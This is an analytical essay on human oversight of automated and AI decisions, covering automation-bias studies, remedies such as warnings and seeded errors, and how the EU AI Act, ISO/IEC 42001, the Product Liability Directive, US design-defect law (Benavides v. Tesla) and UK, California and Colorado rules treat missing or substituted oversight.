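Lack of time is the most obvious explanation for missed errors, and the UK recruitment review found managers who barely glanced at low-scoring applicants. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with AI advice. They switched from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from wrong to right in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate in those cases. Giving reviewers more time may therefore reduce the size of their mistakes but not the number.

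A reviewer with plenty of time still needs information from outside the tool. The citations that misled Chanda's doctors came from the same system as the wrong answers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's turned out well, so they couldn't learn when to trust it. Colleagues are another independent source, but Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that AI's apparent certainty may discourage professionals from asking them.

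Some people defer to a machine even when they have time and other sources. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, could consult conventional references and didn't have to use ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Incentives can lead a reviewer to accept an error she has noticed. Thirteen of the Joint Research Centre's participants gave follow-up interviews, in which they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Incentives may also explain why American judges override algorithms mainly to detain people. A judge may face public anger if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

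Finally, people stop looking carefully for something they hardly ever see. In a 2005 study of simulated baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. The trial in Pakistan put errors in half the cases, so it probably understates this problem. A caseworker who reviews 20 decisions a day from a tool that makes one error in every 500 will see an error about once every five weeks. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another have the same problem.

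### Which remedies work?

The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The errors still misled them, though the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Green reviews earlier research on automation, which found that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Explanations of AI output have a poor record of helping overseers catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Experience may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment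 where people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to understand a system and interpret its output, but these findings suggest that may not be enough to catch errors. An explanation may still help the person affected by a decision to challenge it.

A warning about a particular case seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. Three other language models produced the ratings, so an automated check was helping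 the human one. That check would presumably fail if all the models made the same mistake.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, but Chanda's doctors all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. A 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved on conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Recording a first answer also lets the organisation count how often staff abandon a correct decision after seeing the tool's answer.

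Seeded errors are mistakes planted to test whether reviewers are paying attention. The trials with doctors used them to measure automation bias, not to reduce it, so they don't show whether occasional test cases would keep reviewers alert. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could do something similar with false fraud flags, provided none of them could stop a real payment.

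### Who gets the blame?

Green's second objection is that a human check can make a bad system look acceptable. His example is *Loomis*, in which the court doubted COMPAS but was reassured that judges could depart from its scores. He thinks the court contradicted itself by wanting the scores to improve sentences but upholding Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. If the court distrusted the tool, he argues, it should have demanded a better one or kept it out of sentencing.

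Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who choose a system to those who have to use it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest a Black man, all three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, even though the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more carefully, but the detective hadn't chosen the software. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

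The argument about blame seems stronger than the one about legitimacy. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems requires him to show that officials would have rejected those systems without the rules, but some agencies would surely have bought the software anyway. He adds that even perfect oversight would not address the objection that police facial recognition expands surveillance. That is true, but it supports banning that use, and a legislature can ban some uses and require oversight of others.

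### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it should use one for a particular decision and show that people can oversee it. He doesn't want the algorithm to run without a human check. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool, including whether their overrides differ by race.

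The agency would have to show that oversight works before it could bring the algorithm into human decisions. Green would allow mainly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, and accepts that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

Walter (2023) similarly argued that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proof that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's article noted that oversight can succeed, as when drivers take over from a self-driving car in danger, but called for mandatory tests in the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, doesn't expressly require such tests.

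A laboratory test can still overstate how well an overseer catches errors, because participants know they are being watched and encounter far more errors than they would at work. A good result would therefore justify a trial period more easily than permanent reliance, and continued monitoring matters at least as much as the first experiment.

### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human oversight can argue that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats fairness as a matter of accountability and empathy as well as equal treatment. Green himself cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also notes that automated decisions often leave people without notice or a real chance to object. None of the experiments above measured whether people affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant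 with a gap in her CV, could explain their circumstances to someone who would listen.

This is a good reply, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Having a doctor sign a refusal in 1.2 seconds is no more respectful to the patient than having a computer issue it, and a caseworker who never speaks to the claimant gives her no chance to contest the decision. The reply is also weak when the purpose of oversight is physical safety, because a worker beside a robot arm needs it to stop and gains nothing from a human overseer who reacts too late.

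Organisations can measure these other purposes too. A benefits agency could record how many claimants put their case to someone with the power to change the decision, whether they did so before payments stopped, and whether they received reasons that answered their objections.

### Which human check should an alternative have to match?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to replace its caseworkers' review with a second program that rechecks every flag. In a hypothetical test with 100 wrongful flags, the program catches 45. Caseworkers catch 20 in their present working conditions and 60 when they have enough time and the claimant's full file. How good the program looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. It catches more than twice as many errors as the agency's current review, but fewer than a properly run review and far fewer than an ideal reviewer who catches everything.

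Judging an alternative to human review against an ideal reviewer would protect people badly, because it could keep a worse human check in place. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that compared standard reading of mammograms by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. Standard reading detected 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported reading detected 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms among healthy women and 44% less reading work. Both methods would have failed a test that demanded perfection, but the trial compared the new method with what radiologists actually achieve. It doesn't justify removing radiologists, because they still took part in the AI-supported reading.

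The agency's current review is also the wrong baseline. If an agency gave its caseworkers only 20 seconds per flag, almost any software would look like an improvement. An agency shouldn't benefit from failing to give its overseers the training and support that Article 26 will require.

The fairest baseline is therefore the measured performance of human reviewers who have the resources the law requires and check the same cases as the alternative. In this example, the program would have to catch at least 60 wrongful flags, and the agency would have to show separately that claimants could still contest a decision as effectively as before. If well-resourced caseworkers caught only five of the 100, matching them would prove very little, and the agency would have to ask whether to use the fraud tool at all.

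## Is a system without human oversight treated as defective?

The rules that deal with missing oversight use narrower terms than "structural deficiency", which is not a standard legal category. A high-risk system that people can't oversee does not conform to the AI Act's requirements. An auditor applying ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, would record a nonconformity in the organisation's management system. A court hearing a compensation claim asks whether the product was defective. Each term has its own test, so a product can fail one and pass the others.

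### Non-conformity under the AI Act

Suppose a software company wants to launch a tool for ranking job applicants in January 2028, a month after Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to recruitment. Recruiters can read the rankings but can't override or reverse a rejection, so the tool almost certainly breaches Article 14.

Before the launch, the vendor must draw up an EU declaration of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Article 47* page, it must state that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The vendor can't truthfully state this about a system without human oversight, and by drawing up the declaration it takes responsibility for compliance. But vendors of recruitment tools assess their own conformity, so a false declaration may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

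According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a vendor that discovers the fault after launch must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its customers. Withdrawal stops the tool from reaching new customers. A recall covers copies that customers already have, and the vendor can carry it out by disabling them. If the tool runs on the vendor's own servers, an update that adds a working override may be the quickest solution.

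If the market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must also check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. That may be enough time to add a button, but a vendor that has to redesign how its tool passes decisions to other software may need longer, and would then have to take the product off the market until it finished.

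If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

Formal failings, such as a missing or incorrectly drawn-up declaration, are treated more leniently. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, the authority first gives the vendor time to correct the failing and restricts the product only if it persists. A missing override doesn't seem to count as a formal failing, even if the vendor calls it a mistake in the declaration. An accurate declaration would have to admit that the tool had no override, and the vendor still couldn't lawfully sell it.

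Providers and deployers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A supermarket chain with a turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €120 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of at most €300,000, which may be less than the cost of rebuilding its product.

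When setting a fine, authorities consider factors such as how many people were affected, whether the company acted deliberately, and whether it reported the breach itself. They can also consider "losses avoided", which might include the wages a company saved by not employing reviewers. They also look at whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct, which could matter to an employer that had paid a GDPR fine for letting software reject applicants without human involvement.

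Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the benefits agency with the fraud tool might not face a fine. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, but authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching Article 14 or 26 until the duties in those articles apply.

If the supermarket chain buys a well-designed ranking tool and assigns nobody competent to oversee it, the chain breaches Article 26 and risks a fine under the same limits. The chain has to find and train an overseer, but the vendor has nothing to correct.

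### When an auditor accepts the omission

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and gives organisations more freedom to leave measures out. Its Annex A lists reference controls, which are measures for managing the risks of AI. The controls on responsible use cover human oversight, though none of them has that name. An organisation compares its own measures with the list, then records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it applies, which it leaves out, and why. According to ISO/IEC (2023), organisations can take a risk-based approach so that each use of AI has an appropriate level of control.

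The supermarket chain could probably justify having no human review for software that only files applications by vacancy, since a mistake would only put a CV in the wrong folder. It would struggle to justify the same omission for its ranking tool by saying that recruiters are busy. The chain can exclude only the reference controls, not the standard's main requirements, such as risk assessment and internal audits. Even if the auditor accepts an exclusion, it doesn't exempt anyone from the AI Act.

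A justified exclusion is not a nonconformity, because the chain has done what the standard requires. It is a nonconformity if the chain leaves out a control without explaining why, or claims to apply one that it doesn't.

Auditors classify these findings under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies. ISO/IEC (2025) added requirements for AI audits in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. An auditor can also classify a finding as major if there is significant doubt that effective control is in place, or if several minor findings about the same requirement point to a systemic failure.

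Suppose the chain's statement promises that someone will read a sample of low-ranked applications every week. The finding would probably be minor if the recruiter missed one week in August, but major if nobody had read a sample since the spring. Advisera's *ISO 9001 Audit finding clarification*, a consultant's advice on the quality management standard, adds that a minor finding becomes major if the organisation doesn't resolve it by the deadline.

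The certification body must verify that the chain has corrected any problem classified as major before the chain can get its certificate, but for a minor problem it only has to accept the chain's plan to correct it.

Under this distinction, a company can be certified even when the audit shows that it fails a requirement. The Dutch accreditation body RvA argued that nobody should issue such a certificate. In the case it objected to, a company had received an ISO 9001 certificate although its management review left out two required topics. The company had added them to its template but would not use the new version until the following year. European Accreditation defended the two categories in its published answer and said the classification depends on the nature and context of the finding. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that every oversight control was working on the day of the audit.

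### When can a court presume a defect?

Fines and audit findings don't compensate an injured person, but a breach of safety law can help that person win a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, according to the National Law Review.

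A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a court presumes the defect in three situations:

- the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements;
- an obvious malfunction during normal use causes the damage.

A claimant who relies on a breach of a safety requirement must also show that the requirement was meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered, according to a European Parliament summary. The law firm Reed Smith counts the AI Act among the relevant safety laws. Article 14 should qualify in many injury cases, since the stated aims of oversight include preventing risks to health and safety.

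For example, a hospital might use an insulin pump whose AI adjusts the dose. A nurse notices that a patient's blood sugar is falling, but the pump gives her no way to override the AI, and the patient suffers brain damage. If the pump was a high-risk system and the manufacturer put it on the market in 2029, the patient could cite the breach of Article 14, and the court would presume that the pump was defective.

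The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by proving that the pump was as safe as people were entitled to expect, perhaps because it had a reliable automatic cut-off. It could also dispute causation, for instance by showing that the patient's brain damage had begun before the pump changed the dose.

A patient injured by a pump first sold in 2027 would have a harder case. The new directive would apply, but Article 14 doesn't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, so the missing override would not breach Article 14. The exemption for older designs might also cover later units of the pump. The patient could still rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, or prove the defect in the ordinary way.

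The directive also doesn't help everyone harmed by a lack of oversight. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with some exclusions. If a ranking tool wrongly rejects an applicant, her lost chance of a job isn't covered, and she would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

If the pump conformed but the hospital never trained the nurse to use its override, the patient's claim would more naturally be against the hospital. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows national rules on contracts and fault, which the patient could use.

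Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They generally can't make their rules stricter or looser than the directive, so the presumption should work much the same way across the EU. But a claimant sues under her own country's legislation and has to check that it is in force. If her country misses the deadline, she generally can't rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, although the court must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

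### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts can find a design defective even if no law required the missing safeguard. The tests vary by state. A jury may have to decide whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design the manufacturer could have used.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

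Autopilot had a human overseer, since McGee could steer, brake or switch it off at any time. The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it did too little to keep drivers engaged and let them use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge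 Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case appears to be pending as of early December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mainly objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If Tesla remains liable, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court multiplied only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

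The Chamber's objection has some force. Manufacturers need to know what they have to build, and a jury that sees one terrible crash may not consider how a stricter attention monitor would affect millions of ordinary journeys. But if a company were liable only for omitting features its competitors already had, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

The case shows that a manufacturer can be liable when it relies on a person to supervise a system and does too little to keep that person attentive. It does not establish that every system with an inattentive overseer is defective, because jury verdicts don't bind other courts and the jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee.

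### Where missing human involvement only changes the rules

Other laws do not treat the absence of a person as a product defect. An employer can generally comply with the UK, California and Colorado rules on automated decisions without adding a human reviewer to the original decision, as long as it gives applicants the required notice and other safeguards. Clinical software isn't defective just because a doctor can't check its reasoning, though the FDA may regulate it as a medical device.

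When a solely automated decision breaches the GDPR, the organisation is at fault for how it made the decision. A court may order the organisation to explain or undo the decision without finding anything wrong with the software. US federal agencies must stop high-impact uses of AI that lack the required safeguards, even if the software works well.

### Missing or merely broken?

An oversight component that doesn't work can have different consequences from one that was never there. Under Article 14, however, a stop button that doesn't work is no better than a missing one, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively.

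The case is harder when a ranking tool has a working override and trained overseers, but the overseers still miss most of its mistakes. The vendor and the employer may both have complied with the Act. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk. The authority can therefore act on poor results even when it can't identify a missing feature, but it presumably couldn't impose a fine for breaching Article 14 if there was no breach.

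In an ISO audit, failing to carry out a promised control can be worse than never having adopted it. The chain may have a good reason for not adopting a weekly review, but not for promising one and then failing to do it.

A defect may also be easier to prove in court when a control is broken than when it is missing. If the insulin pump sold in 2027 had an override button that did nothing when the nurse pressed it, the patient could argue that there was an obvious malfunction during normal use, without relying on Article 14. If the pump had no button, it would be working as its manufacturer intended.

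Adding the missing component later protects future users but doesn't cancel a claim for an earlier injury. The new directive doesn't discourage improvements, since a court may not find a product defective *solely* because a better version came later. American federal courts similarly don't allow a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a software update with more alerts, more than four years after the crash in Key Largo.

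| Regime | Component missing | Component exists but doesn't work | Main consequence | Can the organisation cure the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider | Non-conforming system | Non-conforming system, or a compliant one that presents a risk | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines for a breach | Yes, within 15 working days at most once an authority finds non-compliance |
| AI Act, deployer | Breach of Article 26 if nobody oversees the system | Breach if overseers lack competence, training, authority or support | Fines | Yes, by assigning and supporting suitable people |
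| ISO/IEC 42001 | No finding if the exclusion is justified; otherwise a nonconformity | Minor or major nonconformity | Delay or loss of the certificate | Yes; a plan is enough for a minor finding |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Presumed defect if the omission breaches a relevant safety rule | Presumed defect on the same ground, or after an obvious malfunction | Compensation for injury and other covered damage | Only for future users |
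| US design-defect law | Possible design defect | Possible design defect, as in *Benavides* | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Only for future users |
| UK and California rules on automated decisions | Decision without human involvement, often lawful | Treated the same way if the reviewer's part is nominal | Notice and other safeguards | No cure needed if the safeguards are in place; real review avoids these duties in future |

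## What does the law accept in place of a prescribed oversight measure?

A company whose AI system lacks a prescribed oversight measure may argue that it has something just as good. For example, a vendor whose software controls the pumps and valves in a town's water mains might argue that the software doesn't need a stop button because an engineer can halt it from her phone. A letting agency whose software rejects tenants without human review might promise that a person will reconsider any rejection on request. Either company might also claim that its automatic safeguards work so well that nobody needs to be involved.

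Three kinds of substitute are called "equivalent", and the law accepts some more readily than others. The AI Act leaves vendors largely free to choose the technical means by which people oversee a system. Several laws on automated decisions accept human review after a decision in place of a human decision beforehand. Very few rules let a company operate a system with no human involvement.

### Departing from a standard

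A provider can comply with Article 14 without following any technical standard. *Standard Setting*, a guide to the Act from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says that providers may ignore the harmonised standards and rely on their own reading of the law. They then lose the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden to public authorities to prove that a system does not comply.

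The presumption applies only where the standard covers the legal requirement, and a vendor can follow just part of a standard, according to the text of the Act in Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*. If the future oversight standard required a physical button, the water vendor could follow the other clauses and design its own way to halt the software. It would then have to prove compliance only for that design.

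The Commission can also write technical rules itself, called common specifications. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 121* describes them as an "exceptional fall back solution" for when the standards bodies don't deliver a suitable standard. Common specifications create the same presumption, but the Act is stricter with a vendor that departs from them. The vendor must "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto", according to paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

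The last word could refer to the specifications or to the requirements. It probably refers to the specifications, because any solution that meets the requirements is trivially equivalent to them.

| What the vendor follows | Presumption of conformity? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Yes, as far as it covers the requirement | The authority must show that the system does not comply |
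| Common specification | Yes, as far as it covers the requirement | The authority must show that the system does not comply |
| Its own solution, where no common specification exists | No | The vendor must show that the system complies |
| Its own solution, where a common specification exists | No, unless it follows a harmonised standard | The vendor must also justify that the solution is at least equivalent |

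No common specification on human oversight appears to exist as of early December 2026, so the "at least equivalent" test can't be applied yet. The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, which meets one of the conditions for adopting a specification. But the Commission must also conclude that it can't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period, which would be hard to argue while the draft oversight standard is going through approval. If the Commission did adopt a specification and later cited a harmonised standard, it would have to repeal the parts of the specification that overlap with the standard.

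### What the vendor must document, and who checks it

A vendor that designs its own solution has to explain it in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a vendor that has applied no harmonised standard must describe in detail how it meets the requirements. In every case the file must also include:

- an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs;
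- any trade-offs the vendor made in choosing its technical solutions;
- the system's limitations and foreseeable sources of risk;
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
- a plan for monitoring performance after the sale.

Annex IV does not require a comparison with the measure the vendor left out. A vendor that wants to persuade a sceptical authority should probably include one anyway, and test both designs on the same faults.

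According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, nobody outside the company checks this file before launch for most Annex III uses, including water supply, recruitment and public benefits. The company that benefits from a claim of equivalence is therefore the first to judge it, and an authority might not read the file until something has gone wrong. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses but does not appear to have done so.

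Biometric systems get more scrutiny. The vendor needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, if it applies only part of the harmonised standard or if no standard or common specification exists. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Makers of products such as medical devices also have a reason to follow the standards. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended rules in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer can use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that uses its own design for just the stop function could therefore need an outside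 assessment.

### Why a person has to remain

None of this allows a vendor to replace the human overseer with a machine. Even a solution that departs from a common specification must meet the Act's requirements, and Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the system. The vendor can choose how to make that oversight possible, but a design that nobody can oversee doesn't meet the requirement, however safe it is.

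Paragraph 4 gives overseers their powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which could justify leaving out a particular power. For example, a stop function may add little to software that produces one report a month and does nothing in between. But paragraph 1 has no such qualification, so a vendor would still have to show that people could oversee the software effectively without that power.

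The Spanish agency AESIA reads the Act in much the same way. Its non-binding guide requires a human presence at some point in the process and warns that the transfer of control to an AI system "cannot be total". It also suggests that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance need to be.

### Replacing a stop button

Suppose the water vendor's current design has a stop button in a control room that is staffed day and night. Pressing it returns the pumps to fixed settings that keep the pressure safe. The vendor removes the button from a version it plans to launch in 2028. The new software changes to the fixed settings automatically if the pressure leaves a set range or two sensors disagree. A duty officer at the water company, who may be at home, can also monitor the system and trigger the same change from a laptop.

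This design can meet Article 14 without any argument about equivalence. The article allows "a similar procedure" instead of a stop button, and the officer's remote command is one. She would also need to be able to understand what the software was doing and override a single valve setting.

The result changes if the officer only receives a text message after the software has shut itself down. The automatic switch might be reliable, but no person could interrupt the system if the switch failed to trigger. The design would probably also fail if she had to telephone the vendor and wait for its engineers to agree. If the vendor supplied the officer as a service, the water company would still have to assign oversight to her and make sure she had the authority to act.

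The vendor also has to show that oversight is effective in practice. Suppose it simulates 100 faults. In 80 of them the pressure surges suddenly, and in 20 a sensor sticks at a normal reading while the real pressure slowly rises. These results are hypothetical:

| Design | Surges stopped in time (of 80) | Stuck-sensor faults stopped in time (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in a staffed control room | 24 | 15 | 39 |
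| Automatic switch alone | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Automatic switch and duty officer | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Automatic switch and staffed control room with a button | 78 | 15 | 93 |

The new design stops more than twice as many faults as the old one, mostly because software reacts to a surge faster than a person can. But people now stop nine of the faults that only a person notices, down from 15. Article 14(2) makes oversight especially important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so an authority could reasonably care more about that drop than about the higher total.

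Still, the total matters to the people who drink the water, and making the vendor return to the old design would be perverse. The vendor could keep both the automatic switch and the button, or alert the officer when the pressure readings don't match the level in the storage tanks. If it keeps the design without a button, its file should state that the automatic switch can't detect a stuck sensor. The instructions should tell the water company how quickly the officer must respond.

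If the vendor had sold the old version before 2 December 2027, the exemption for older systems might have covered it, but replacing the stop function after that date could count as a significant design change, which would bring the system under the Act. If the vendor had already assessed the old version under the Act, the change might require a new assessment, though the vendor would carry that out itself.

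### When a person looks at the decision later

The letting agency's offer to reconsider rejections raises a different problem, because a person would be involved only after the software has decided. California, Colorado and the UK all allow this to some extent.

From 1 January 2027, California will give people the right to opt out of a business's use of automated technology for significant decisions about them, including on housing. According to *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), a comparison of Colorado and California by the law firm DLA Piper, a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. If a letting agency does this, a prospective tenant has to let the software decide first and can only then appeal to a person.

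In Colorado, she has no right to opt out, but she can request the human review after an adverse outcome. The act doesn't define how much review is "commercially reasonable". Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, an adverse outcome can also be an offer on much worse terms, such as a rent so high that it effectively shuts her out. She is entitled to instructions for correcting false information about her, but not to a correction of the score itself. If the agency refuses a review, she can't sue under the act, which only the attorney general can enforce.

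The UK rules are in Articles 22B to 22D of the UK GDPR. Article 22B allows solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent, or where a contract or legislation provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. For solely automated decisions in general, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government add to these safeguards by regulation.

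According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft guidance requires information about the actual outcome, and repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. A rejected tenant should be able to understand which aspects of her case influenced the result. Without this, she wouldn't know whether to contest her income figure or explain an old debt. The draft also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all decisions if they can't confidently identify whom a decision would significantly affect.

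None of these laws requires the agency to show that later review protects tenants as well as a human decision beforehand would. Legislators and regulators had already chosen to accept later review instead.

### Is later review as good?

The best argument for later review is that it lets reviewers spend more time on the decisions people contest. Suppose the software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and the agency has one reviewer for ten hours. If she reads every application before the rejection goes out, she has 36 seconds for each. If she handles only 50 appeals, she has 12 minutes for each, and the applicants can tell her things that weren't in the file.

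But few people may appeal, as the patients suing UnitedHealth allege of its members, and some who win get nothing useful. For tenants, later review corrects more errors in time than prior review only if

share of wrongly rejected people who appeal × share of those whose rejection the reviewer corrects × share of corrections that come in time > share of errors that prior review would have corrected in time.

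Suppose the hurried prior review would catch 20 of the 100 errors. Suppose also that, under later review, 20 of the 100 wrongly rejected applicants appeal, the reviewer corrects 90% of their cases, and half of the flats are still available. Later review then helps only nine people (20 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9). Holding every flat until the appeal is over would raise this to 18. If clearer notices also persuaded 40 of the wrongly rejected applicants to appeal, and the busier reviewer corrected 80% of their cases, later review would help 32.

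Later review can be better than a rushed check beforehand, but only if the agency makes it easy to use and keeps the outcome open in the meantime. It is a poor substitute when harm is immediate or irreversible, as it was for Uber's suspended drivers. It also leaves the work to the person with the complaint, who may be ill, speak the language poorly or need to find somewhere else to live within days. A right to appeal can offer these people very little, even if the reviewer is excellent.

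An agency could also combine the two, with prior review of borderline cases and appeals for everyone. That would cost more, which is presumably why companies prefer to treat an appeal as a replacement for prior review.

### Existing procedures that count automatically

Sometimes a law treats an organisation as complying because it follows another set of rules. Lawyers call this deemed compliance. Colorado's new act allows it in several ways, and the conditions vary widely.

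Schools and universities covered by the federal law on student records can use their existing correction and appeal procedures in place of a separate human review process. Those procedures must give the student or parent a reasonable way to ask for correction of inaccurate data and, where the act provides for it, reconsideration. A lender can rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires when it refuses a loan, but only if it also contains what Colorado requires. The lender then doesn't have to send a second notice, but it must still offer human review.

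Insurers get the most generous treatment. If an insurer is subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance, the act treats its insurance business as compliant. The insurer doesn't have to show that the other law gives a rejected customer a comparable human review. It must still follow the act when it uses software to hire its own staff.

The 2024 act that this law replaced gave companies a defence if they found and cured a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The 2026 act has no such defence. According to DLA Piper, it replaced the 2024 act before that act took effect, so no company could use the defence.

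Dropping the defence makes some sense, because a company-wide framework for managing AI can't show that a particular tenant received a proper review. But it also removes a reason to adopt such a framework. Companies instead get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, if he considers a cure possible. He doesn't have to offer this cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires at the start of 2030.

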